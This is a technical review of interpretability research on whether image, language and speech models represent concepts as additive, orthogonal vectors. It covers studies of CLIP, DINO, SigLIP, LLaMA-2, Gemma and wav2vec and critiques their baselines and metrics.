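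The image experiments have the same ambiguity. In the Colored-MNIST runs, the 60,000 images included 1,500 of each combination when there were 40 combinations, but only 750 when there were 80. A network gains less from learning each combination separately when it has fewer images of each, which may account for part of the improvement that Uselis and colleagues attribute to diversity.

One of their comparisons fits this explanation. On FSprites with 13 of 14 combinations per value, a vision transformer classified 66.0% of unseen combinations correctly after training on 60,000 images, but 57.3% after training on 120,000. Two runs are weak evidence, and a proper test would increase the number of combinations while keeping the number of images per combination constant.

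## Measurements on pretrained image models

Researchers who study models such as CLIP can't choose which combinations of concepts the models saw in training. They run a grid of captions or images through the finished model and measure its representations. These measurements show what geometry large-scale training produces, but they are much weaker evidence of what causes it.

### Sums of caption vectors in CLIP

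Uselis and colleagues' averaging method comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* by Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), which is mostly about captions. Trager and colleagues wrote a caption for every combination of, for example, three colours and two objects, encoded them with CLIP's text encoder, and computed the centred average for each colour and each object. They called these averages "ideal words" because the vector for "green" is not the encoding of any actual caption.

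Trager and colleagues proved that, on a full grid, these averages minimize the squared error among all approximations that sum one vector per concept, so no other choice of concept vectors would give a higher R² of factorization.

They also explained why CLIP's caption vectors might be sums in the first place. CLIP's training objective treats the dot product of a caption vector $u_x$ and an image vector $v_y$ as a log probability, up to a constant:

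$$\log p(x,y)=u_x\cdot v_y+c$$

If the vector for "red car" is a shared vector plus one for "red" and one for "car", its dot product with an image vector is a sum of three terms, and the probability of the caption given the image is a product with separate factors for colour and object. The converse also holds if the image vectors span the whole space, so caption vectors are then exact sums if and only if colour and object are independent given any image. A picture of a red car next to a blue bike breaks this condition, since "red car" and "blue bike" both fit the picture but "blue car" doesn't. Independence is more plausible for pictures of a single object. Wang and colleagues related products to sums in the same way for image generators.

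To see whether the sums are useful, Trager and colleagues had CLIP label images with an attribute and an object. MIT-States contains objects in various states, and UT-Zappos contains shoes. The usual method compares each image with a caption for every possible pair. They compared it with two cheaper methods, which use separate vectors for attributes and objects:

| Dataset | Vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
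|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | One caption per pair | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Separate captions | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT-Zappos | One caption per pair | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT-Zappos | Separate captions | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT-Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, 360 ideal words did better than 28,175 pair captions, although every method got most pairs wrong.

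Sums can work well as classifiers in this test even when the caption vectors are far from additive. Trager and colleagues show that if the best-fitting attribute for an image is the same whichever object the caption names, replacing the caption vectors with sums doesn't change the predicted attribute.

Unlike images, captions can share words, as "red car" and "red house" do, so some of the additive structure may come directly from the input. One of the paper's examples avoids this overlap by using "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", whose vectors still form a roughly regular shape when projected into three dimensions.

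Trager and colleagues also used image vectors to find a picture of one particular item of clothing in a described scene, given five example pictures of the item. They took the caption vector for "a person wearing a shirt" in that scene, subtracted the average image vector for shirts, and added the average image vector for the particular shirt. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first, rose from 17.6 with the caption alone to 37.0. Without the subtraction, it was 22.1. The difference between two averaged image vectors therefore carries over to new scenes to a useful degree, even though one average comes from only five pictures.

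### Right angles and composition scores

Instead of captions, Stein and colleagues used 1,001 rendered images of single objects from CLEVR, with three colours and three shapes, and 261 photographs of birds from CUB, with three colours and three sizes. A third dataset, Truth, has 1,125 true or false statements about three topics. According to the paper's experimental setup, its representations come from the language model Llama-2 13B Chat, but an earlier passage attributes the representations for all three datasets to CLIP.

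In each dataset, the cosines between the averaged vectors of different concepts were close to 0, while those between vectors of the same concept were not. Balanced averaging produces this pattern even from arbitrary codes, as the calculation for their theorem showed. Each bird vector also averages only about 87 photographs, and the noise from averaging so few pushes cosines towards zero.

Stein and colleagues also tested composition more directly. They measured the cosine between each image and each concept vector, then trained a linear model to recognize combinations such as "red sphere" from these cosines. The score is the mean average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every red sphere above all other images and does the same for every other combination. They compared vectors averaged from labelled data with vectors that various methods had found without labels:

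| Concept vectors | CLEVR | CUB | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from labels | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal components | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Matrix factorization (NMF) | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

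The paper's text gives 0.971 instead of 1.000 for the labelled averages on CLEVR, which would put them slightly below principal components.

A perfect score doesn't establish linear factorization, because a network that gave each combination of concepts an arbitrary code in a high-dimensional space would also score 1. A red sphere would still have a high cosine with both "red" and "sphere", and no other kind of image would, so adding the two cosines would rank the red spheres first.

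The result for NMF, which splits representations into learned parts, suggests that judging concept vectors one at a time can mislead. For each vector, Stein and colleagues measured the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. On CLEVR, the NMF vectors averaged 0.907, but their composition score was only 0.780.

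The three shapes scored at least 0.998, but the colours scored between 0.79 and 0.84, which brought the average down to 0.907. Weak colour vectors may account for part of the low composition score, because a model that detects red poorly will have trouble finding red spheres however the vectors combine. They probably don't account for all of it, since dictionary learning separated the same six concepts slightly worse, at 0.887 on average, but had a higher composition score of 0.891.

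Stein and colleagues designed Compositional Concept Extraction around the orthogonality pattern. The method finds a subspace in which the images form clear clusters, treats the clusters as the values of one concept, removes that subspace from the representations, and repeats the search in what remains. The concept subspaces are therefore orthogonal by construction. On CLEVR the method matched the labelled averages, but on the birds and the statements its concepts composed no better than those from k-means, which does not require orthogonality. Forcing concept subspaces to be orthogonal is evidently not enough to make the concepts compose.

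### Two combinations per value

A test on new combinations is harder to pass with arbitrary codes. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues ran such a test on four pretrained models: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, another trained with DINO, the larger DINOv2 ViT-L/14, and CLIP ViT-L/14. The two DINO models learned from images without labels or captions. Applying their result about learning from two combinations per value, the researchers solved for each model's concept vectors using only that many combinations, then used the vectors to classify images of the remaining ones.

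No model reached the perfect accuracy that the result predicts for exact sums of independent concept vectors, but the best model for each dataset exceeded 90% on at least one concept. All four models exceeded 90% on the backgrounds of the rendered animals in PUG-Animal. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, scale, orientation and the identity of the animal.

Uselis and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of partial linearity. Errors could also arise because the concept vectors overlap, since the classifier projects each representation onto them. In the earlier example $(a+b,\ b)$, perpendicular projection can confuse colours even though the representation is an exact sum. The accuracies therefore depend on both additivity and orthogonality.

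They also trained ordinary classifiers on the frozen representations, choosing the best of a linear probe and two small neural networks. Pretraining reduced the need for diverse examples but did not remove it. All the pretrained models did better on unseen combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all of them improved when the classifier saw more combinations per value.

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues did not report cosines or R² for pretrained image models, because these models may represent information other than the concepts under study. This is a good reason to omit the plain R², but a weaker reason to omit the cosine, since averaging over enough balanced data removes unrelated variation.

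### Cosines in the 2026 survey

A year later, Uselis and colleagues did measure cosines in pretrained models, using datasets that largely avoid this problem. They listed 28 versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, with about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The CLIP family includes retrained variants such as OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns to match images with captions, but its loss treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question.

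The main survey used three grids, each with exactly one image per combination:

| Dataset | Concepts and number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | Background 64, animal 68, size 3, texture 3 | 39,168 |
| dSprites | Colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 64,800 |

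The concepts include position and background, which earlier experiments left to vary freely, so the additive effects of these properties cancel exactly in the averages. Each animal vector is the average of 576 images, and each size vector in PUG-Animal is the average of 13,056.

Uselis and colleagues centred the concept vectors and measured the mean absolute cosine similarity between them in the model's own space, without projection or whitening. The pretrained models averaged 0.09 to 0.12 across concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 within concepts. The gap remained when they used all 32 × 32 positions in dSprites instead of a 10 × 10 selection.

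The within-concept average depends on how many values each concept has, so it is not a neutral reference point. If the values of each concept had vectors of equal length, spread as far apart as possible, the average would be 0.26 for PUG-Animal, 0.19 for dSprites and 0.37 for MPI3D. The measured averages are higher because many concepts occupy few dimensions. In an OpenCLIP model, a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the variance between the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites. Any two vectors along one line have an absolute cosine of 1, so a high within-concept average mainly shows that models represent quantities like size and position along lines or gentle curves.

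### Untrained networks and random directions

Whether 0.09 to 0.12 counts as nearly orthogonal depends on the comparison. Uselis and colleagues compared it with an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 whose weights were still random, which averaged 0.32 across concepts. The formula for random directions gives a much lower baseline. The representations in the survey have between 384 and 1,280 dimensions, so the comparison looks like this:

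| Source of the vectors | Mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Untrained network, across concepts | 0.32 |
| Pretrained models, across concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Random directions in 384 dimensions | 0.041 |
| Random directions in 1,280 dimensions | 0.022 |

The concept vectors are about three times closer to orthogonal than in the untrained network, but their cosine similarities are two to five times larger than those of random directions.

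The untrained network shows what the architecture and the images produce without learning. Similar images give similar inputs, and a network with random weights may respond to all of them along a few shared directions. The drop from 0.32 to about 0.1 is therefore good evidence that training changes the geometry, but it doesn't show that training separates these concepts in particular.

Training may simply spread representations over more directions. The average absolute cosine between random directions is 0.32 in about six dimensions, and 0.09 to 0.12 in about 44 to 79 dimensions. If an untrained network varies mainly along six directions and a trained one along sixty, the cosine between any two unrelated groups of images would fall about as much as the cosine between concepts did.

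The formula for random directions assumes that a model uses all its dimensions equally. No real model does, so cosine similarities above that baseline are not a sign of failed training. However, they provide no evidence that the models have a special tendency to keep concepts apart.

A third baseline would address that question better. A researcher could shuffle the images of a trained model among the cells of the grid, recompute the concept vectors, and measure their cosines. The shuffled groups would keep the model's uneven spread of variance but have no connection to colour or shape. If the real concepts had a lower average cosine than the shuffled ones, the model would separate those concepts more than arbitrary groups of the same images.

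For someone who wants to edit a representation, whether a cosine of 0.1 between two concept vectors is acceptable depends on the size of the edit and on how sensitive the model is to the other concept, which the edit also changes. Comparisons with an untrained network or random directions are not relevant here.

The untrained baseline also varies with the setup. On ImageNet-AO, the collection of adjective and noun pairs, Uselis and colleagues found a cosine of 0.49 for the untrained network, both within and across concepts. CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, 0.10 between nouns, and 0.14 between adjectives. CLIP's vectors look more orthogonal here than in the main survey, but each was estimated from only about 40 images, and the gap between 0.07 and 0.10 is small.

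### How much of the representation is a sum

Cosines can be low for arbitrary codes, so Uselis and colleagues also measured R². They first projected the representations onto the span of the probes' weight vectors and whitened the result. The probes have one weight vector for each concept value, so the projection for PUG-Animal keeps at most 138 dimensions.

After whitening, R² is the unweighted average, across directions, of the share of variance that the sum of concept vectors reproduces. In the toy example, one dimension encodes the first concept and the other contains only a little noise. Whitening gives the two dimensions equal weight, which lowers R² from 0.991 to 0.564. The sum reproduces nearly all the variance in the first dimension but only about 13% in the second, which is above zero because averages fitted to a finite grid always reproduce some noise by chance.

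The pretrained models had a whitened R² of 0.4 to 0.6 on the three datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the untrained network. The ranges overlap slightly because the untrained network's score varies between datasets, but every pretrained model scored higher than the untrained network on the same dataset.

These R² values rule out arbitrary codes, which the cosines could not do. On PUG-Animal, with 134 independent directions for concept vectors and 39,168 combinations, arbitrary codes would have an R² of about 0.003. Choosing the directions with probes could raise that somewhat, but hardly to 0.4. The representations therefore have additive structure, and those of the untrained network have it to a lesser extent.

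They are still far from the exact sums that the theorem about stable probes requires. The toy example also shows that a score near 0.5 is ambiguous. Half the directions might be perfectly additive and the other half not at all, or every direction might be half additive. These cases would have very different consequences for a probe that relies on only a few directions.

The 40% to 60% that the sum fails to reproduce is harder to attribute to noise than it would be in a dataset of ordinary photographs. Each grid has one image per combination of the listed concepts, so the representation depends only on those concepts, apart from small accidental differences between photographs in MPI3D. The missing part must therefore come from interactions, in which the effect of one concept depends on another. For example, changing an animal's texture may change the representation differently in snow than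 in a forest.

Uselis and colleagues found that this remainder was spread over many directions in CLIP ViT-L/14 and a SigLIP 2 model, and concluded that it was unstructured. But interactions between 64 backgrounds and 68 animals could easily fill many directions, and whitening makes an even spread more likely. The result rules out one or two dominant interactions, but there could still be many small ones.

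### Factorization and accuracy on held-out combinations

If additive structure helps a model handle new combinations, models with a higher R² should do better on them. In the main experiment, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each grid and tested them on held-out combinations. They averaged the accuracy over all the concepts in the dataset (six for dSprites).

Models with a higher whitened R² were more accurate on all three datasets, and the untrained network scored lowest on both measures. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, with three random seeds. It became flatter on dSprites and MPI3D when nearly every model was close to perfect accuracy.

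This result concerns R². Uselis and colleagues did not plot accuracy against the angles between concepts, and the pretrained models' average cosines are so similar that they could explain little of the difference between those models. The correlation is therefore not evidence that a low cosine predicts performance on new combinations.

Even for R², the correlation with accuracy on new combinations could partly reflect overfitting, because R² is computed in the space spanned by the same probes whose accuracy it is meant to explain. Probes that fit chance features of their training images will point partly in irrelevant directions, which lowers their accuracy on new combinations. This can also lower R², because projection keeps the irrelevant directions and whitening gives them the same weight as any others.

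The probes affect the score. For the same frozen model, R² rose as the probes trained on more combinations, levelled off, and then jumped when they had seen nearly all of them, even though the representations had not changed. The ranking of the models stayed the same, however, which suggests that the score also reflects real differences between their representations.

Uselis and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using CLIP-style captions as probes, such as "A picture of a small object". These probe vectors come from the text encoder, so they can't overfit the test images. Models with a higher R² were again more accurate on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO. But a poor match between a model's captions and its images could still lower both R² and accuracy. Accuracy was also measured on all the images, without a separate set of held-out combinations.

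The relationship is also weaker for single images than for whole models. The researchers looked at the images in ImageNet-AO that a SigLIP 2 model represented most and least additively. R² was generally above 0.75 for the most additive images and below 0.10 for the least additive. The model misclassified some of the first group and correctly classified some of the second.

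## Measurements on pretrained language and speech models

The surveys of image models used ordinary cosines in whatever coordinates training produced. This is defensible for CLIP because its training objective depends on the angles between embeddings. A language model's training objective does not determine the angles between its vectors, so researchers who study language models first have to choose a definition of "orthogonal".

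### Coordinates that training leaves open

A language model turns the text so far, $x$, into a representation $\lambda(x)$ at its last layer. It also stores an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of the next token depends only on the dot products between the two:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

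Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's output vectors can change without affecting its predictions. Multiplying every output vector $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every representation $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves their dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Adding the same vector to all the output vectors also preserves the predictions, because it changes every token's score by the same amount. However, these transformations can change the cosines between output vectors to almost any value. The rescaling problem in recommender systems is the special case in which $A$ stretches each coordinate separately.

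Park and colleagues choose an inner product that reflects meaning. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They say the output vectors represent the concept linearly if the vectors in every pair differ in the same direction. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because one of the four combinations would need a word that is both French and Russian.

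By definition, a causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. The empirical question is whether one inner product, chosen without looking at the concepts under test, can make many of them orthogonal in this way.

### The covariance of the output vectors

To find such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that knowing the value of one concept for a random vocabulary word gives little information about the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that the word is French does not make it more likely to refer to a woman.

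Suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, and their directions form the columns of a matrix $G$. If $M$ is the matrix of the causal inner product and each direction has length 1 under it, orthogonality gives $M^{-1}=GG^{\top}$. The assumption about random words gives $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=GD^{-1}G^{\top}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries that the argument doesn't determine. The researchers set $D$ to the identity matrix, and they acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. The result is

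$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

The covariance is computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token counted once. This formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

The earlier example $(a+b,\ b)$ shows the effect. Let a vocabulary consist of four tokens with the output vectors (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Then

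$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The colour direction (1, 0) and the shape direction (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but their causal inner product is 0. When a matrix $A$ transforms all the output vectors, the resulting change in their covariance exactly cancels $A$, so causal cosines depend only on what training determines.

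If each token $y$ is given the score $u^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma(y)$ for concept $u$, the causal cosine between two concepts equals the correlation between their scores across the vocabulary. In the example, the scores are $a$ and $b$, which are uncorrelated. The measure therefore depends on the vocabulary, and because every token has equal weight, a rare word fragment counts as much as "the". As a sanity check, Park and colleagues verify in an appendix that scores for separable concepts are uncorrelated, but this adds nothing because, by this formula, it is the same measurement as the cosine.

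### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They took 22 concepts from a standard set of word analogies, including verb forms, plurals, and countries with their capitals, and added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common words and rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and its direction is the average difference over those pairs.

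They first checked that the directions exist. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the difference between the left-out pair's vectors onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

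Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. On its own this is modest evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01. Whitening also pushes vectors towards orthogonality, as does the large amount of noise in a direction estimated from four word pairs.

The pairs that did overlap are more informative because neither noise nor whitening would produce that overlap. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while English and German each have their own.

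The language pairs also include two directions whose overlap a good measure must detect. The English-to-French direction ends at French, and the French-to-German direction starts there. If the three languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the two directions would have a cosine of −0.5. The ordinary cosine did not detect the overlap, but the causal inner product gave a high value for this pair. It gave a value near zero for English-to-French and German-to-Spanish, which have no language in common.

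In LLaMA-2, the ordinary cosine worked better than the theory predicts. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it too, although the contrast between common and rare words overlapped with many of them. Park and colleagues suggest that the initialization or training may favour output vectors that spread evenly in all directions. The choice of inner product mattered more in Gemma-2B, which uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. In that model, the ordinary cosine did not reflect meaning, but the causal one did.

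The method handles only binary concepts whose word pairs consist of single tokens, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes. For example, "prince" and "princess" can't serve as a pair in LLaMA-2, which splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". The method also applies only to the last layer, where the model combines representations with output vectors. Most work on steering and erasure concerns earlier layers, and the derivation doesn't provide an inner product for those.

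### Animals and the step to mammals

Some concepts have no natural opposite. For example, "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore give categories such as "animal" their own vectors in the whitened space.

Under their definition, adding the animal vector to a representation must make the next token more likely to be an animal without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird or of "dog" against "cat". Every animal token therefore has the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other token has a dot product of 0 if the origin is in the right place. The researchers then choose the vector's length so that each animal token projects exactly onto its tip.

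From this they prove that the animal vector is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal":

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the animal vector because the step changes the odds of mammals against other animals, and the animal vector must not change those odds. The step from "mammal" to "bird" is orthogonal to the animal vector for the same reason, and successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal to one another.

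The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" themselves are far from orthogonal. Suppose they are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the vector for "bird" is (1, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal". But "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.71, and "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5. A mean absolute cosine over these vectors would suggest entanglement even though each level of the hierarchy adds an independent direction.

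To test the prediction, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which represents about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. They estimated each category's vector by searching for a direction along which the category's words have nearly equal projections, far from those of the rest of the vocabulary.

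The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 is the tip of the vector, the held-out words had projections close to 1 and random words had projections close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the projections of the held-out words also fell to 0. Words in the same category therefore have something in common that is not an artifact of the estimation.

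They also calculated how much each vector would change the log odds between tokens:

| Vector added | Change for its own contrast | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change for that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

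The averages in the last column are close to 0, so the vectors barely change the lower contrasts on average, but the theory predicts 0 for every pair of tokens. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically change by a factor of about three. In the whitened space, the difference between two random tokens along any direction of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41, so these pairs are only slightly more uniform than random ones.

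Finally, the researchers measured the cosine between each parent vector and the vector from that parent to its child. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, and the results were similar for LLaMA-3-8B. When they centred Gemma's output vectors without whitening them, these vectors were no longer orthogonal.

### The same geometry for nonsense

Two 2024 analyses on the forum LessWrong argued that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the researchers' code to six emotions and to five meaningless categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals, and joy appeared orthogonal to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories also formed the corners of a regular figure,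 which the 2024 paper had presented as the geometry of natural categories. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same patterns after replacing the output vectors with random ones.

The second analysis also explains why. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal, and any made-up hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. Suppose six tokens, $a$ to $f$, have orthogonal unit vectors, the first three are "bleggs", and $a$ is a kind of blegg called a "lant". The post represents "blegg" by the sum of its three vectors, which has the wrong length, so the dot product between "blegg" and the vector from "blegg" to "lant" is 1 − 3 = −2. With the average, $(a+b+c)/3$, it is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the made-up hierarchy does satisfy the theorem and the post's objection holds. Real vocabularies are much larger than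 the number of dimensions, but in 2,048 dimensions unrelated vectors are still orthogonal to within about 0.02.

Arbitrary codes produced orthogonal concept vectors on a balanced grid for a similar reason. The cause here is that the categories are nested. Every lant is a blegg, so the average over bleggs includes the lants.

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied on the forum, pointing out that the joy plot never used an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Joy and sadness therefore overlap, as two kinds of emotion should under the theory. He also reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy. This is weaker evidence, because the same calculation on two unrelated vectors of equal length would give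 0.71.

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added three. How much each one shows depends on what unrelated vectors would do:

- **Random parents.** The researchers replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from 0. They take this as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the orthogonality. But the step from parent to child has the parent's vector subtracted from it, so two orthogonal vectors of equal length always give −0.71. This baseline would look the same in a model with no structure at all.
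- **Shuffled output vectors.** With every token's vector reassigned at random, the cosines stayed near 0. An appendix to the paper derives this from nesting alone, which confirms the forum analyses.
- **Shuffled vectors with separate samples.** The researchers then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near 0.

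The last baseline is the strongest. For unrelated vectors, the algebra gives −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many, which agrees with the result. Real categories do not show this shift because their vectors hardly depend on which words are sampled. So nested word lists do not fully explain the geometry, and words in a category share a component.

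But the baseline does not show that training made those components orthogonal. If a model gave animals one shared component and mammals another, each in a random direction, the two directions would be nearly orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions anyway, and the plot would look the same.

Categories with the same parent give better evidence of learned structure. In the real model, "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, and cosines generally follow distance in WordNet. After shuffling, the similarity between siblings disappears, while parents and children remain similar because they still share words. Neither nesting nor high dimension can make siblings similar, so this overlap between concepts is the paper's most convincing result.

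### Speakers, speech sounds and tones

In 2023, Liu, Tang and Goldwater reported that models trained on unlabelled English speech represent speakers and phones (individual speech sounds) in nearly orthogonal subspaces. They proposed that this happens because any speaker can produce any phone, which makes the two statistically independent.

Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested the idea on other languages and on lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. They used wav2vec 2.0, a speech model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, in versions trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese and in an untrained version. They gave each version recordings in those four languages and Thai.

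They averaged the representations for each phone, each speaker and each tone, much as in the image studies, and took the principal components of each set of averages. To compare two subspaces they used a score called cumulative residual variance, or CRV. For phones with speakers removed, it works like this:

1. Find the principal directions $x_i$ of the phone averages, and the variance $v_i$ along each.
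2. Find the principal directions $y_j$ of the speaker averages, in order of importance.
3. Remove the first speaker direction from the phone averages and compute how much of their variance remains. Then remove the second, and so on.
4. Summarize the remaining shares in one number.

After $m$ removals, the remaining share is

$$R_m=1-\frac{\sum_i v_i\sum_{j\le m}(x_i\cdot y_j)^2}{\sum_i v_i}$$

The score is 1 if the subspaces are orthogonal. It is close to 0 if the phone averages vary mostly along one direction and the first speaker direction coincides with it.

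CRV differs from principal angles because it uses the weights $v_i$. Suppose 80% of the phone variance lies along one direction and 20% along another. If the first speaker direction coincides with the larger one, removing it leaves 20% of the phone variance. If it coincides with the smaller one, removing it leaves 80%. The principal angles are the same in both cases. CRV is also asymmetric, because removing the speaker directions can eliminate a larger share of the phone variance than removing the phone directions eliminates of the speaker variance.

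The phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal in every combination of training and test language, with little variation between layers. Gubian and colleagues removed up to 35 directions for these two concepts. Removing 35 random directions out of 768 would take away only 4.6% of the variance on average, so unrelated subspaces would score near 1, and the untrained model is the more useful comparison.

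Tones were somewhat less separate from speakers than phones were, and the trained models' advantage over the untrained one was smaller for tones. This makes physical sense because tones and voices both differ in pitch. Orthogonality was highest when the model had been trained on the tonal language of the recordings.

Between tones and phones, the test language mattered most. Orthogonality was highest for Mandarin, lower for Vietnamese and lowest for Thai. The researchers compared this with how strongly tones and phones depend on each other in the recordings. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for fully dependent ones, and computed it separately for the three parts of a syllable:

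| Part of the syllable | Mandarin | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consonant | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Vowel | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| Closing consonant | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.179 |

The languages rank in the same order in every row, and this order matches that of their CRV scores. Gubian and colleagues call this far from conclusive because there are only three languages, but they see it as support for the idea that models represent independent properties in orthogonal subspaces.

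The averaging could explain the difference in overlap more simply. Ordinary averages mix the vectors of concepts that occur together, so Thai recordings would give more overlap than Mandarin ones in any model. This is also consistent with the weak effect of the training language, which would be surprising if the overlap reflected what each model had learned. Weighting every combination of tone and phone equally would help distinguish the two explanations.

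In the same study, linear probe accuracy for phones and tones rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end, while speaker accuracy peaked around layers 2 to 4. The orthogonality of phones and speakers barely changed over the same layers, so neither measure could replace the other in these models. Tones were harder to decode than phones in almost all cases, even though chance accuracy is much higher with four to six tones than with around 40 phones.

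### Overlap where tasks share a computation

Overlap can also be a sign that a model reuses the same mechanism for different tasks. Feucht and colleagues asked a model questions about dates, times and sums, and measured the overlap between two tasks' answer subspaces as the average cosine of the principal angles. They compared this with the overlap between random 16-dimensional subspaces, using 1,000 pairs.

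The overlap rose well above this baseline around layers 16 to 20, where Llama-3.1-8B also computes the answers. At layer 18 the model adds the two inputs as ordinary numbers, so six months after August becomes 6 + 8 = 14. Later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the representation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

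The random baseline is easy to exceed, though, because the search for each subspace started among the directions in which the representations vary most. Even unrelated subspaces found this way would probably overlap more than random subspaces of the full space. The rise at particular layers and the copying experiment are therefore stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the comparison with the random baseline.

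The same layer also contains orthogonal parts. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that do most of the addition, in groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One group tracks whether the sum is odd or even, and another tracks its last digit. Different groups write in perfectly orthogonal directions. Concepts in this model therefore appear separate when one compares cycles within a task, but overlapping when one compares the same variable across tasks.

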